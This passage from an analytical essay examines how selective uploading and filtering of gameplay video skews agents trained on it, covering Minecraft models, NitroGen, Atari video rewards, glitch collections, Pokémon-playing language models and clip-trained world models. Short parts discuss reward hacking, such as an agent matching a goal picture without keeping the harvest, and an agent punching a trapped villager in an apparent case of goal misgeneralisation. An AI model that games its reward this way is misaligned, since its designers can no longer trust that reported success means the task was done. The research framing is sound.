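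Online video therefore supplied much of the ability, but the untuned model rarely used it. A little extra tuning was enough to bring it out, so the untuned model counts as capable by Shah and colleagues' test, and its failures came largely from how it tended to act. The evidence is imperfect because the contractors' recordings came from the same version of the game as the tests, and the extra training may also have accustomed the model to how that version looked.

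The study's closest comparison between uploaded and unselected play has the same problem. As training went on, the model got better at predicting online players' actions, but after seven passes through the data it got worse at predicting contractors' actions. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have played differently or that their game may have looked different. A few steps of training on the house recordings also improved predictions for the other contractor recordings, which favours the second explanation, though the researchers call this evidence inconclusive.

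Training on the house recordings may also have created a new distortion. If the 213-fold increase applies to the original 0.19, the agent was making about 40 crafting tables an hour, more than seven times as many as contractors made in general play. Every house recording began in a new world, and many contractors spent the first two minutes making tools. An agent trained on little except openings might keep repeating them. None of these recordings came from a video site, so giving contractors a narrow task can skew an agent's behaviour even without selective publishing.

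Baker and colleagues then gave the agent an explicit goal. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes to obtain. An agent that started with random behaviour earned almost no reward. One trained on online videos and then on the early-game clips made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute games, found diamonds in almost 20%, and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The figures for people with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%.

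This success depended on preserving the habits the agent had learned from videos. Training penalised the agent for departing from the behaviour of the video-trained model, and without that penalty it never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The researchers wanted the agent to copy people whenever it saw no difference in value between its options. It therefore followed uploaders' habits where the reward gave it no reason to prefer one option, although the penalty weakened as training went on.

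### Narration as a reward

In *MINEDOJO*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) learned a reward from what players say in their videos, so that someone could tell an agent to do a task such as shearing a sheep. They collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, with 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of English transcript. The transcripts average about 127 words a minute, so the collection heavily favours people who talk while they play.

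The reward model MineCLIP learns to score short clips paired with the words spoken during them higher than mismatched pairs. To teach an agent a task, the researchers describe the task in a sentence and let the agent act. MineCLIP repeatedly compares the sentence with the last 16 frames, and reinforcement learning favours actions that raise the score. The reward thus measures how much the agent's view resembles footage in which people use similar words.

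For eight tasks, Fan and colleagues could check success directly in the game. They compared MineCLIP with rewards that people had written by hand for each task:

| Task | Success with MineCLIP | Success with hand-written reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% |
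| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The sheep results suggest a problem with the learned reward, because agents in the same setting learned these tasks much more often with a hand-written one. The results don't show that the agents learned a different goal, since a weak or noisy reward can leave an agent incompetent without giving it another goal, and success rates don't measure what the agents did instead. The results also varied widely between training runs. The comparison did not measure whether narrators talked more about cows than sheep, so that possible explanation remains untested.

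Narrators may leave out much of the information needed to learn a reward. Someone who says "let's build a house" may spend the next minute chopping trees, and someone who has just finished the roof may be talking about lunch. Few people announce each block they place. These are inferences from everyday experience, but *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) reports that the released version of MineCLIP suffers from misalignment in the YouTube data. Retraining the same kind of model on a rebuilt YouTube dataset produced a more effective reward, so at least part of the weakness came from the data.

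That work also adds a rough measure of progress based on how large the target object appears on screen, so an agent gets more reward as it approaches a sheep. This should help an agent that would otherwise wander, but the measure can't distinguish getting close to a sheep from shearing it, so it still rewards something other than the task itself.

Narration also influenced which tasks the researchers set. MineDojo includes 1,560 creative tasks, which have no simple test of success, and 1,042 of them came from YouTube tutorials. Examples include making an automated mining machine and growing a cactus up to the sky. A language model produced another 302 after seeing tasks that the researchers had written or taken from YouTube. Tutorials were a sensible source because Fan and colleagues wanted interesting tasks, but people make tutorials about projects they consider worth explaining to an audience.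 Routine goals such as keeping a farm going are therefore less likely to appear.

For creative tasks, MineCLIP both provided the training reward and estimated whether the agent had succeeded. Agents scored 91.6% at digging a hole and 97.6% at laying carpet, but if an agent had found a way to make the view look right without doing the task, MineCLIP could have counted that as a success. Fan and colleagues report good agreement between MineCLIP and human judges on a subset of tasks, which makes this less worrying for those tasks.

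### Later frames as goals

Narration is unnecessary if the video itself can supply the goals. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes Pan, a 4-billion-parameter model released in July 2026 that takes a picture as its goal. Alex, one of the company's founders, says Pan was trained on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video.

Pan learns through hindsight relabelling, which uses later frames of a video as the goals for earlier ones, so nobody has to choose the goals by hand. If a player tries to jump across a ravine and falls in, the recording becomes a valid example of how to reach the bottom. Many of the goals are dull, because even a video about a spectacular castle will contain many frames of someone fetching stone, and each of those can serve as a goal. Alex says there are still enough difficult goals for the model to learn from.

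From pairs of frames, Pan learns a value function, which estimates the probability of reaching the goal frame from the current one. It needs no record of keypresses for this, because it only has to predict which scenes follow which. Pantograph also trains the model to predict the next frame for a player heading towards a given goal. A smaller dataset with recorded actions then connects these predictions to controls. Learning to act becomes easier at that point, since the agent can look for an action that improves its chances now instead of planning the whole route. (The value function also tries to infer from the video how skilled the player is.)

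Relabelling removes some selection bias, but how much depends on what people select for. For a given starting point, the methods that appear in videos of a particular outcome follow this rule:

P(method | outcome, published) ∝ s(method, outcome) × P(outcome | method) × P(method)

If publication depends only on the outcome, the publication rate s is the same for every method that reaches it and cancels out. Suppose 2% of players try to leap a ravine and 98% build a bridge, and that leaps succeed 10% of the time and bridges 90%. Leapers then make up about 0.2% of the players who get across. If people publish all successful crossings at the same rate, leapers also make up about 0.2% of the crossings in the videos, and an agent that copies how players crossed will nearly always build a bridge.

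The correction fails when people prefer to publish videos of one method of reaching the goal. If they publish half of all successful leaps but only 0.5% of everything else, leapers make up about 18% of the published crossings. The value function is also wrong, because 92% of published leaps succeed, compared with 90% of published bridges. Leaping therefore appears slightly safer, even though it fails nine times out of ten. An agent that leaps for this reason has the goal its user gave it but a false belief about how to reach it.

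Value estimates can be wrong even if publication depends only on the outcome. If people publish half of all successful crossings and 0.5% of all failures, leaps still appear to succeed 92% of the time. Bridges now appear to succeed 99.9% of the time, so the agent would make the right choice between them. But if no bridge is available, it might leap when it should turn back. Relabelling can't replace the missing failures because it can only use those that people uploaded.

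Outcomes that nobody filmed never become goals in training. A model may still generalise to new goals, and Pantograph reports that Pan can reach goals unlike those it trained on, but the model has less evidence about how players reach them. Goals of preventing something are especially hard to infer from video. If a player lights a path so that monsters won't appear, the video shows an empty path, which looks much the same as one where no monster would have come anyway. Editing out an hour of gathering stone may also make a finished wall seem to follow directly from standing in an empty field, unless the training process detects the cut.

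Pictures can also be poor descriptions of what someone wants. Pantograph's write-up has a section on reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what its designer intended. Goals given as pictures clearly leave room for this. One of Pan's test goals is to harvest a crop and replant it. A picture of the replanted field shows young plants, but it may not show whether anyone kept the harvest. An agent could in principle match the picture without keeping the harvest, even if its training videos were a perfect sample of how people play.

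### Distorted goals, defaults or skills

The three systems provide better evidence of distorted defaults and gaps in skill than of distorted goals. A default is what an agent does when its instructions or rewards leave the choice open. The copied agent clearly had defaults, but the experiments don't show how much selective publishing contributed to them. Measuring that contribution would require training one agent on what a group of players uploaded and another on everything the same players did, then testing both in the same version of the game.

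The most direct evidence of a default overriding an instruction comes from a side experiment with Video PreTraining. The researchers used the roughly 17,000 hours of video that had captions to train a version of the agent that also received text. Sentences such as "I'm going to collect seeds" made it collect more seeds, and similar sentences worked for wood and dirt. It did not respond reliably when told to hunt or gather flowers. When it had the materials for both a wooden and a stone pickaxe and the text asked for the weaker wooden one, it often made the stone one anyway. The researchers thought it was following what players usually craft next, but it may not have understood the sentence well enough.

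In a more alarming case, the agent at first seems to have a wrong goal. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, studied the version of the agent trained to make diamond pickaxes, which normally begins by walking to the nearest tree and punching it for wood. They put a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and held him in place with invisible barriers. In about 30% of episodes, the agent punched him to death, which takes around 20 punches. When villagers were free to move, they ran away and the agent did not keep pursuing them.

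Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, but they also say that the agent mistakes the villager for a tree. If so, the agent is still trying to get wood and has a false belief about what is in front of it. The case doesn't meet the stricter test, which requires an agent to know the right option is available and competently pursue another. It also provides little evidence about selection, because the agent learned to value wood from both the videos and an explicit reward.

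Gaps in skill are easier to recognise when the goal is explicit. Alex describes Pan as much less consistent than the conventional programs that control game characters, though capable of more varied behaviour. By October 2026, other agents could do far more in Minecraft by writing programs instead of copying keypresses. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, told four such agents to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, and left them to organise themselves. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths. To someone who knows the instruction, those deaths look like mistakes or accepted setbacks, but a learner that saw only a compilation of them would find it much harder to work out what the agents were trying to do.

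## Speedruns, exploits and controller-overlay videos

OpenAI had to infer Minecraft players' keypresses because most videos don't show them. Some players show theirs with software that draws a controller in a corner of the screen and lights up each button as they press it. NVIDIA used these videos to train NitroGen, a model released in December 2025 that plays many games. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) report in *NitroGen* that these "input overlays" were once used mainly by speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, and have since spread to other experts and to casual players. Speedrunners skip whatever they can and often exploit glitches, so an agent that copies them might pick up goals that most players don't have.

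### From controller pictures to training data

The team collected 71,000 hours of video, which came from YouTube and Twitch according to The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to create universal AI agents for all worlds with NitroGen*. The raw collection contains 38,739 videos by 818 creators. The average video lasts an hour and 50 minutes, which suggests full play sessions rather than highlight clips. Even a speedrun of that length includes a lot of ordinary running and jumping. But the average creator supplied about 87 hours, so the model learned from the habits of several hundred people who chose to display their controllers.

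To find the overlay, a program compares 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of common controllers. A network then takes pairs of consecutive frames and predicts which buttons are down and where each joystick points. Magne and colleagues trained this network on 8 million frames made by pasting controllers with known inputs onto game footage. In test recordings from six games, its button predictions were correct 96% of the time, and its joystick predictions had an R² of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. The team covered the overlay before training NitroGen, because a model with access to the controller image might copy the buttons from it without learning to play.

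NitroGen learns by behaviour cloning and produces the next 16 actions from a single frame. It can't plan far ahead, and it takes no instructions, so nobody can ask it to explore a level or hurry through it.

Magne and colleagues tried to balance the data by combining keyword searches with deliberate choices of content, so as to cover many games, genres and skill levels and both casual and competitive play. The dataset spans more than 1,000 games, but the hours are spread unevenly. Fifteen games have over 1,000 hours each, so together they account for more than 15,000 of the 40,000 hours left after filtering. Action role-playing games make up 34.9% of the hours, platform games 18.4% and action-adventure games 9.2%. The researchers acknowledge that the data is skewed towards action games and games played with a gamepad, and that this may limit the agent in strategy and simulation games, which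 rely more on planning. They don't report what share of the footage is speedruns, so the earlier speedrun calculation can't be repeated with real figures.

### What the activity filter removes

When Magne and colleagues trained on all 71,000 hours of footage, the model predicted "press nothing" too often, as early versions of Video PreTraining had done before its developers deleted idle frames. The team then kept only segments in which the player pressed a button or moved a joystick in at least half of the timesteps, which left 55% of the footage.

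The rule discards whole segments, so it also discards useful actions next to a long wait. If a player hides behind a crate for most of a segment and then slips past a guard, the filter removes both actions. It keeps short pauses in busy segments. Players also tend to press little while they read dialogue, study a map or wait for a moving platform, so the filter probably removes much of this behaviour. It removes less of other kinds of caution, such as creeping forward or holding up a shield, because the player is giving input the whole time. Some of the discarded footage, such as loading screens and streamers chatting with viewers, is presumably not useful anyway.

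The rule could change what a cloned agent does. Suppose 80% of players who meet a patrolling guard wait for him to leave, and 20% run past. The filter keeps every segment in which the player runs, but only one in eight in which the player waits. Waiting then falls to a third of the remaining examples, and an agent that copies them will run past the guard two-thirds of the time. Anyone watching might conclude that the agent was in a hurry or didn't mind being caught, even though most players waited. The filter causes this bias because it selects segments by what players did in the situation, not by which situation they were in.

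An outside test gives weak evidence that NitroGen seldom stands still for long. Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, ran the released model five times on the first level of the shooter Quake, for up to two minutes per attempt. In four of the five attempts, its longest spell of standing still was under six seconds. For Pixels2Play, a model trained on recordings of people using a keyboard and mouse, the longest spells ranged from 6.8 to 34.5 seconds. NitroGen typically covered almost twice as much ground as Pixels2Play, but it got no farther from the start, killed nothing and never finished the level. An agent might behave this way if its training data rarely showed anyone waiting. But two of NitroGen's attempts ended early because it died, and Malyshau had to translate its gamepad controls for Quake without a jump button. The two models also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate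 the filter's effect.

Robots provide better evidence that missing examples of stillness matter. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Every training demonstration began with a task and ended when the robot had completed it, and some of the data had its motionless steps removed. The researchers gave the policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible. All six moved the robot in every episode, and five completed one of the tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" did not stop any of them.

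Jang and colleagues also trained a policy on data in which 15% of the instructions were blank, vague or random letters, and the correct response to these was to hold still. When given such an instruction, the policy never completed a task, but it reliably kept the arm still in only one of three training runs. A policy trained the same way without those examples moved every time, so the lack of them was at least part of the reason it moved. The finding applies to NitroGen only by analogy, because the robot demonstrations were made for teaching and a blank instruction isn't the same as a guard worth waiting for.

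### What NitroGen's scores measure

Magne and colleagues tested NitroGen on 30 tasks in ten commercial games. The tasks included boss fights, journeys to a particular place and feats specific to one game. The agent attempted each task five times, and people judged whether it had succeeded. In the May 2026 version of their paper, average completion ranges from 37.9% to 61.5% depending on the kind of game and task. The agent did about as well in randomly generated levels as in fixed ones. If it had mainly memorised speedrunners' routes, it should have done noticeably better in the fixed ones.

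The training also helped the model learn a new game. The researchers withheld an action role-playing game, then trained the model on 30 hours of recordings from it and compared the result with an identical network trained on those 30 hours alone. The model completed 73.3% of combat tasks, compared with 48.3% for the other network, and 60.0% of navigation tasks, compared with 48.0%. The difference was smaller on tasks that depended on features specific to that game, at 66.6% compared with 63.3%. Overlay videos therefore taught general skills such as fighting and navigating levels.

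We can't tell from these scores which goals the agent prefers. Since NitroGen can't follow instructions, the team picked tasks where the opening image makes it fairly clear what to do. An agent that had learned to skip optional fights would probably still fight a boss in a closed arena, because it would have nowhere else to go. If a navigation task ends at a particular door, an agent that clipped through a wall to reach it would score the same as one that walked there, unless the judges counted clipping as a failure. Failures are ambiguous too, since a lack of skill could also explain them.

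### A reward from one playthrough

NitroGen copies players without being given a reward. In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind made a reward from a single YouTube playthrough for each of three Atari games in which points are so rare that an agent acting at random almost never earns any. They first had to make the videos comparable with the game, since uploads differ in colour, size and shape. They trained a network on three videos per game to judge how far apart in time two frames were, or a frame and a snippet of sound. This taught the network to represent the same moment in the same way across recordings.

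They then took one video and placed a checkpoint every 16 frames. The agent earned 0.5 points whenever its screen looked enough like the next checkpoint or the one after that, so it had to follow the player's route roughly in order. They trained the agent on this reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, and in some runs they added the game's own points.

| Game | Average human score | Agent with video reward only | Agent with video and game rewards | Scores in the YouTube videos |
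|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,743 | 37,233 | 58,175 | 6,100–242,900 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 54,912 | 76,813 | 27,334–114,000 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 98,213 | 98,763 | 101,500–101,800 |

All 13 videos show better play than the average human's, although Aytar and colleagues say they chose the videos for their varied appearance. The selection of good players was useful here because the aim was to get past obstacles that earlier agents could not. A video with 51 times the average score would have badly misled a learner trying to find out how people usually play Montezuma's Revenge.

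The video reward was still a substitute for the intended goal. With that reward alone, the agent scored 36% less in Montezuma's Revenge than it did with the game's points added. It may have stuck to the route at the expense of points, or the game's points may just have helped it learn. In principle, checkpoints reward anything the player did, including a pointless detour or a glitch. They may be worse at getting the agent to wait where the player waited, because checkpoints taken while the player stands still look nearly identical and the agent can collect them in quick succession.

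### Collections of glitches

Some collections mostly show things going wrong. *CLIP meets GamePhysics* (2022) introduced a dataset of 26,954 videos from 1,873 games, taken from a section of Reddit where players share bugs and other odd behaviour in game physics. The purpose was to let developers search for bugs by typing a description. People post there because something strange happened, so the selection function is high for a car that flies into the sky and close to zero for one that drives down the road.

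Bugs are hard to find in ordinary gameplay recordings. *Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (2023) notes that popular streamers' videos often last two to eight hours, and a developer has to find the moment when the bug occurs. Clips that players have already picked out save developers that search, but developers can't use them to estimate how often bugs happen in normal play.

Researchers then select further from these videos. *GlitchBench* (2023), which tests whether models can spot glitches, sampled 1,000 of the Reddit videos and looked for glitches that a person could recognise from a single frame. This produced 513 images, to which it added 75 artificial ones and, for contrast, 330 normal frames from YouTube walkthroughs. About 64% of the frames in the test show glitches, which is reasonable for a test but far too high as an estimate of how often games glitch. The single-frame rule also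 favours glitches that look dramatic over those that corrupt a saved game without any visible sign.

Even a bug collection contains some ordinary play. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026) reports that the Reddit set had no verified labels, and that many of its games had only one or two candidate videos with no clear glitch. The paper's own benchmark narrows the collection to 5,238 videos from 120 games, with checked descriptions and timestamps for each glitch.

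None of these projects set out to teach an agent to play. If someone used the clips for that, the effect would depend on the method. A world model might learn, falsely, that cars often fly. Hindsight relabelling would label the sky as a goal and the driver's accident as a way of reaching it, though many of the players presumably wanted to keep driving. Speedrunners do trigger glitches on purpose, such as moving inside walls, but they do it to save time.

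### Language models that remember the guide

Language models can also learn about games from text, including walkthroughs. Walkthroughs are selective too, since they list the steps that lead to the end of the game and mostly leave out the time their writers spent lost.

In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked leading models how to progress through several Pokémon games. The models recalled the steps almost perfectly for two official games, Red and Crystal, but under 30% of them for two fan-made games, Brown and Prism. GPT-5, for instance, recalled that some thirsty guards in Red let the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine on a department store's roof, a fact human players have to discover by exploring.

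That knowledge changed how an agent played. On the first frame of Pokémon Red, an agent running on Gemini 3.6 Flash planned to leave town to trigger a scene with Professor Oak. Within 100 rounds of planning and acting, it had chosen its first Pokémon, beaten its rival and started carrying a parcel back to the professor. It then got stuck trying to choose a first Pokémon again. In Pokémon Brown, the same agent wandered in and out of houses and never left the starting town, although it needed to go to the next town south. It may have been looking for a professor near home, as in Red, but Ashok and colleagues don't report that.

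In *The Brave Wanderer*, the blogger qingze makes a similar comparison, giving Claude Fable 5 a budget of 2,000 actions in the official game FireRed and another 2,000 in a little-known fan-made version. In FireRed, Claude wrote down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game showed it, and later won the first badge. In the fan-made game, it got as far as a human would in roughly 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed. It also described itself as "blocked" more than three times as often and lost track of a town it had already visited. As qingze points out, the fan-made game has a harder opening map. There was also only one run of each game, so the lack of walkthroughs may not explain the whole difference.

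The guides an agent remembers can also be wrong for the version of the game it is playing. Google's report on its *Gemini 2.5* (2025) models describes an agent prompted to beat Pokémon Blue. According to PC Gamer, the agent became fixated on finding Tea, an item that exists in the remake but not in the original. Given the prompt, the agent probably wanted to finish the game and falsely believed it needed Tea to do so, but someone who saw only the search might conclude that Tea was its goal.

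In the fan-made game that qingze used, the player is a recruit in Team Rocket, the criminal gang that the hero of the official game fights. While working on the recruit's first mission, Claude used what it remembered about the gang's warehouse from the official version. It also taught one Pokémon a move even though the species can't learn it in any official game. Claude seems to have used old knowledge for a new goal, although the game may have given it little chance to side with the hero.

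### Know-how or aims

These Pokémon runs favour the view that agents acquire what they read or watch as know-how, which they can use when it serves a goal. The evidence is weak because nobody gave the agents a choice between the remembered route and a different goal. The agents also relied on walkthroughs, which describe how to finish a game, rather than on speedrun tricks that skip most of it.

An experiment could offer that choice in a level with both a staircase and a glitch that jumps straight to the exit. The agent would first have to show that it can use either route when asked. The researchers would then start it from the same position many times and change only the instruction or the glitch's effect:

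| Situation | Glitch learned as know-how | Glitch learned as an aim | False belief that the glitch helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to finish fast, and the glitch is quicker | Glitch | Glitch | Glitch |
| Told to collect every coin on the stairs | Stairs | Glitch | Glitch, if it expects to get the coins |
| Told to finish fast, after seeing that the glitch is now slower | Stairs | Glitch | Stairs, once it corrects the belief |

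If the glitch works and the aim is to finish fast, all three agents would behave alike, so the test can't distinguish them. A test is informative only when the agent knows that using the glitch means giving something up. Even then, the result could be a matter of degree. An agent might use the glitch if it would lose one coin by doing so, but take the stairs if it would lose fifty.

Jang and colleagues' robot study shows how to run such a comparison. They used 200 starting positions and kept the objects and random seeds the same while they changed the instruction. They also checked whether the robot had completed any of the ten tasks, not just the one they asked for. In two of the policies, the instruction determined which task the robot did but not whether it started moving. The glitch experiment should therefore include runs with no instruction, because an agent might take the stairs whenever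 someone asks and still use the glitch by default.

This test wouldn't work on NitroGen as it stands, because the model doesn't process instructions and its input is a single frame, so it has no memory of the glitch failing a minute ago. Researchers could instead train copies of it further with different rewards, one for speed and one for coins, and measure how long each copy keeps using the glitch after it stops earning reward. If the coin-collecting copy dropped the glitch almost at once, the videos would mainly have taught it a technique. If it kept using the glitch through much more training, that would suggest something more like an aim, provided that the copy had tried the stairs often enough to learn that using them earns more.

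The activity filter would be easier to investigate because the footage it rejected was already in the collection. Researchers could train one model on busy segments only and another on the same number of hours drawn from all 71,000 hours, with loading screens and chat breaks removed from both sets. Testing both models on the same patrolling guard would show whether the filter had made the first model less likely to wait.

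## Game clips saved after something remarkable happens

NitroGen collected whole play sessions and then cut out the quiet stretches, but on Medal, a platform for sharing short gameplay clips, players never save most quiet stretches. According to GamesBeat's *Medal appoints Ken Colton as CEO following General Intuition spin-off*, Medal's software runs in the background while someone plays on a computer and can detect and save exciting moments automatically. Players can also save the last stretch of play after something notable happens. In both cases, the decision to keep a recording comes after the outcome, so Medal's clips are selected by outcome on a very large scale.

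### Clips with actions attached

Medal's sister company, General Intuition, trains AI models on these clips. Its chief executive, Pim de Witte, says in GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models* that the models predict the actions people take in video games, which amounts to behaviour cloning. The same article describes action models as generating optimal actions. Both descriptions can be true only if the people in the clips chose well. The company also builds world models and wants its agents to work in robots as well as games.

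Medal has more than 17 million monthly players and is on track to receive 3 billion clips a year, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026). That is about 15 clips per player per month. Few players do 15 remarkable things a month, so many of the clips are probably fairly ordinary. But 15 short clips cover only a small part of a month's play, and heavy users may account for a large share of the clips.

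Medal says the clips come with semantic labels for actions, such as "player moved forward", rather than raw keypresses. It also labels events, such as a goal being scored. Because the actions are already labeled, General Intuition shouldn't need a separate network to guess them, as OpenAI did for Minecraft. The event labels could also help with selection, because they often show how a clip ended.

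Players can opt out, which removes their past data. Medal also plans to clip every game automatically, using a program that learns from the moments people choose to clip now. The program would then select the same kinds of highlights from the games of players who never save clips. It might also make the selection function easier to measure, because engineers could run it on full matches and count what it leaves out.

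### The case for remarkable moments

De Witte considers the selection an advantage. He told TechCrunch in October 2025 that players tend to post their very good and very bad moments, which favours the data most useful for training. When GamesBeat later asked whether players upload only their victories, he dismissed the criticism as shallow. He said the company had access to many kinds of data, including action data from games, and that it was better to start with a very large dataset and work from there. Takahashi (2026), in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models*, quotes him as saying the company sees "more accidents in sim than across the entire USA" on any given day.

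There is a good argument for training on saved clips. An agent that has watched ten thousand hours of people running down corridors will learn little from another hour. It is more likely to fail in situations it has rarely seen, such as a skid or an ambush, and a random sample of play contains very few of those. If a company can train on only a fraction of its footage, filling most of that fraction with corridors seems wasteful.

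In *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) trained world models of the car-football game Rocket League on different amounts of footage. Beyond about 50 hours, more footage did little to make individual frames more realistic, but the models kept getting better at showing the effects of the player's keypresses. They rendered the controls that appeared least often in training less faithfully than common ones, which suggests that more examples of rare actions would help.

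*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) provides more direct evidence. A person watched a robot work, took control when it needed help, and handed control back once it was on course. Adding these demonstrations to the training data improved the robot more than training only on an equal number of longer, ordinary ones.

In the robot study, the operator chose what to record based on the robot's situation, then showed the robot a way out. A clip saved after a disaster usually ends around the time of the disaster. It shows how the player got into trouble, and the recovery gets saved only if it was remarkable too. The study therefore supports collecting more examples of difficult situations, but gives less support to letting players decide afterwards which examples to keep.

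### How saving clips can reverse a ranking

Suppose players in a game can choose between a risky move that wins 10% of the time and a cautious one that wins 60% of the time. They save half of their risky wins, because those are exciting, but only 1% of their cautious wins and 2% of their losses with either move. If they choose the risky move one time in ten, 10,000 attempts would produce these clips:

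| Move | Attempts | Wins | Losses | Saved wins | Saved losses | Wins among saved clips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 50 | 18 | 74% |
| Cautious | 9,000 | 5,400 | 3,600 | 54 | 72 | 43% |

The ranking reverses even though every clip is genuine and the collection includes failures. Selection multiplies each move's odds of winning in the clips by the save rate for its wins divided by the save rate for its losses. This ratio is 25 for the risky move and one half for the cautious move. When players save both moves' losses at the same rate, the ranking reverses once they save risky wins at more than 13.5 times the rate of cautious wins. Here they save risky wins at 50 times that rate.

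An agent that wants to win and learns these win rates from the clips will choose the risky move and win 10% of the time when it could have won 60%. Like the agent that leaps the ravine, it has a false belief rather than a wrong goal.

An agent that copies the clips wins about 42% of the time, compared with 55% for the players, because the risky move appears in 35% of the clips but only 10% of attempts. Copying only the winning clips lowers the win rate further, to 36%, because nearly half of them show the risky move. Russo's result about copying successes doesn't apply here because players don't save all wins at the same rate. It would apply if the agent saw every win, and the agent would then win 59% of the time.

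Someone inferring goals from the clips could make the same mistake as the naive learner in the speedrun example and conclude that players care much more about spectacle than they do.

De Witte's point about very bad moments changes this result. Suppose failed risky moves are funny and players save 20% of them instead of 2%. The risky move then appears to win 22% of the time, which is still too high but correctly below the cautious move's 43%. Saving just over 7% of the risky losses would be enough to restore the correct ranking. But the extra failures also raise the risky move's share of all clips to 65%, so an agent that copied the clips without regard to outcome would win only 28% of the time. The same failures would help a model that predicts outcomes and harm one that copies actions, and General Intuition builds both kinds.

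It is unclear how often Medal's players save their failures. Latent Space's *World Models & General Intuition*, the notes to an interview with de Witte, describes the training material as "peak human gameplay", which suggests that successes dominate. The notes also mention using "negative events" to move from imitation to reinforcement learning, so the company evidently expects to have some failures to learn from.

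### When oversampling works

Collecting extra examples of rare events is sound if the learner knows how overrepresented they are and the data includes both good and bad outcomes. In the example, each saved risky win represents two real ones and each saved cautious win represents a hundred, so a learner that knew the save rates could reweight the clips and recover the true win rates. If players saved no losses, both moves would appear to win every time, and reweighting could not recover the missing losses.

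Starting with a very large dataset, as De Witte prefers, doesn't solve this problem. As in Meng's surveys, more data collected in the same way would make the learner more confident in the wrong figure. Similarly, an agent could learn what a crash looks like from a million recorded crashes, but it couldn't learn how often a particular manoeuvre leads to one unless it also knew how often drivers tried it.

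Medal may be better able to measure how saved clips differ from ordinary play than researchers who gather videos from YouTube. Its software also runs during play that nobody saves, so in principle it could count attempts and outcomes then, with players' permission. De Witte didn't say whether the other data available to General Intuition covers unsaved play. The company has also launched Nerve, a platform that pays people to play games and operate robots remotely. Those recordings could include routine behaviour and ordinary failures, depending on what the company pays for.

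Selection also does less harm when the learner's inputs include everything that determines the outcome. Hu and colleagues note that Rocket League is nearly deterministic once all four players' actions are known. In theory, a world model that receives all four sets of actions should therefore predict much the same next frame whether or not somebody would have saved the clip. But a Medal clip normally shows one player's view. If players save clips in which they dash across open ground and an unseen opponent happens to miss, a model may learn that opponents usually miss.

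Practice in the real game might correct these mistakes. An agent that expected the risky move to win seven times in ten would typically win only once in ten tries, and could revise its estimate. In a world model trained on the same clips, the move might keep winning. This matters because General Intuition is testing world models as training environments for its agents, according to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026).

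### MIRA and the company's results

The most detailed results General Intuition has published concern MIRA, the Rocket League world model that Hu and colleagues built with the AI lab Kyutai and Epic Games. Four people can play in it at once while it generates the video in real time. General Intuition is known for training on clips, but the researchers trained MIRA on 10,000 hours of matches between bots and used no human data, so its results don't show what clips can do. *Rocket Science*, Kyutai's public release of the match recordings, confirms that they contain no human player data.

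The researchers used Medal clips only as a comparison, measuring how busily people play in about 5,000 hours of publicly shared clips. The bots stayed close to 390 actions a minute, while the people ranged from almost idle to bursts of activity, mostly below 350. So even clips that somebody thought worth sharing include some slow play, though they may still overstate how busy people usually are.

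MIRA shows what can happen when routine events are missing from training data for other reasons. The bots rarely leave the ball alone, so the training data has few examples of a ball at rest. When players leave the ball untouched for a while, it tends to pick up speed and roll towards a goal. The bots also begin almost every match by boosting towards the ball, and the model sometimes boosts a player's car at kickoff even when the player holds back. In about 40 minutes of human play, the researchers counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that no player had commanded.

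A highlight collection might produce similar errors, since it too would contain few balls at rest. These are errors in predicting what happens next and aren't evidence of what an agent would want. Missing examples don't always cause errors. MIRA can keep a scene stable when all four cars are standing still, even though the training matches never showed this.

Researchers could use the released matches to isolate the effect of clipping, because the data include the dull parts and the time of each goal and collision. They could train one model on the seconds before those events and another on the same amount of randomly chosen footage, then compare how often each predicts that a shot will score.

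General Intuition has given less detail about the agents that do learn from people's clips. De Witte told GamesBeat that the company had moved its models to real robots much faster than it expected. AlgeriaTech reports that the company needed only eight minutes of real-world data to adapt a model to a four-legged robot, and that one of its agents played Fortnite continuously for 100 hours. The robot result suggests that clips can teach skills that transfer to unfamiliar bodies. A hundred hours of Fortnite must include many uneventful stretches, so the agent can evidently keep playing through them, but the figure doesn't show whether it took more risks than an ordinary player would. No public study measures how the selection of clips affects the agents that learn from them.

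## Dashcam clips and driving logs

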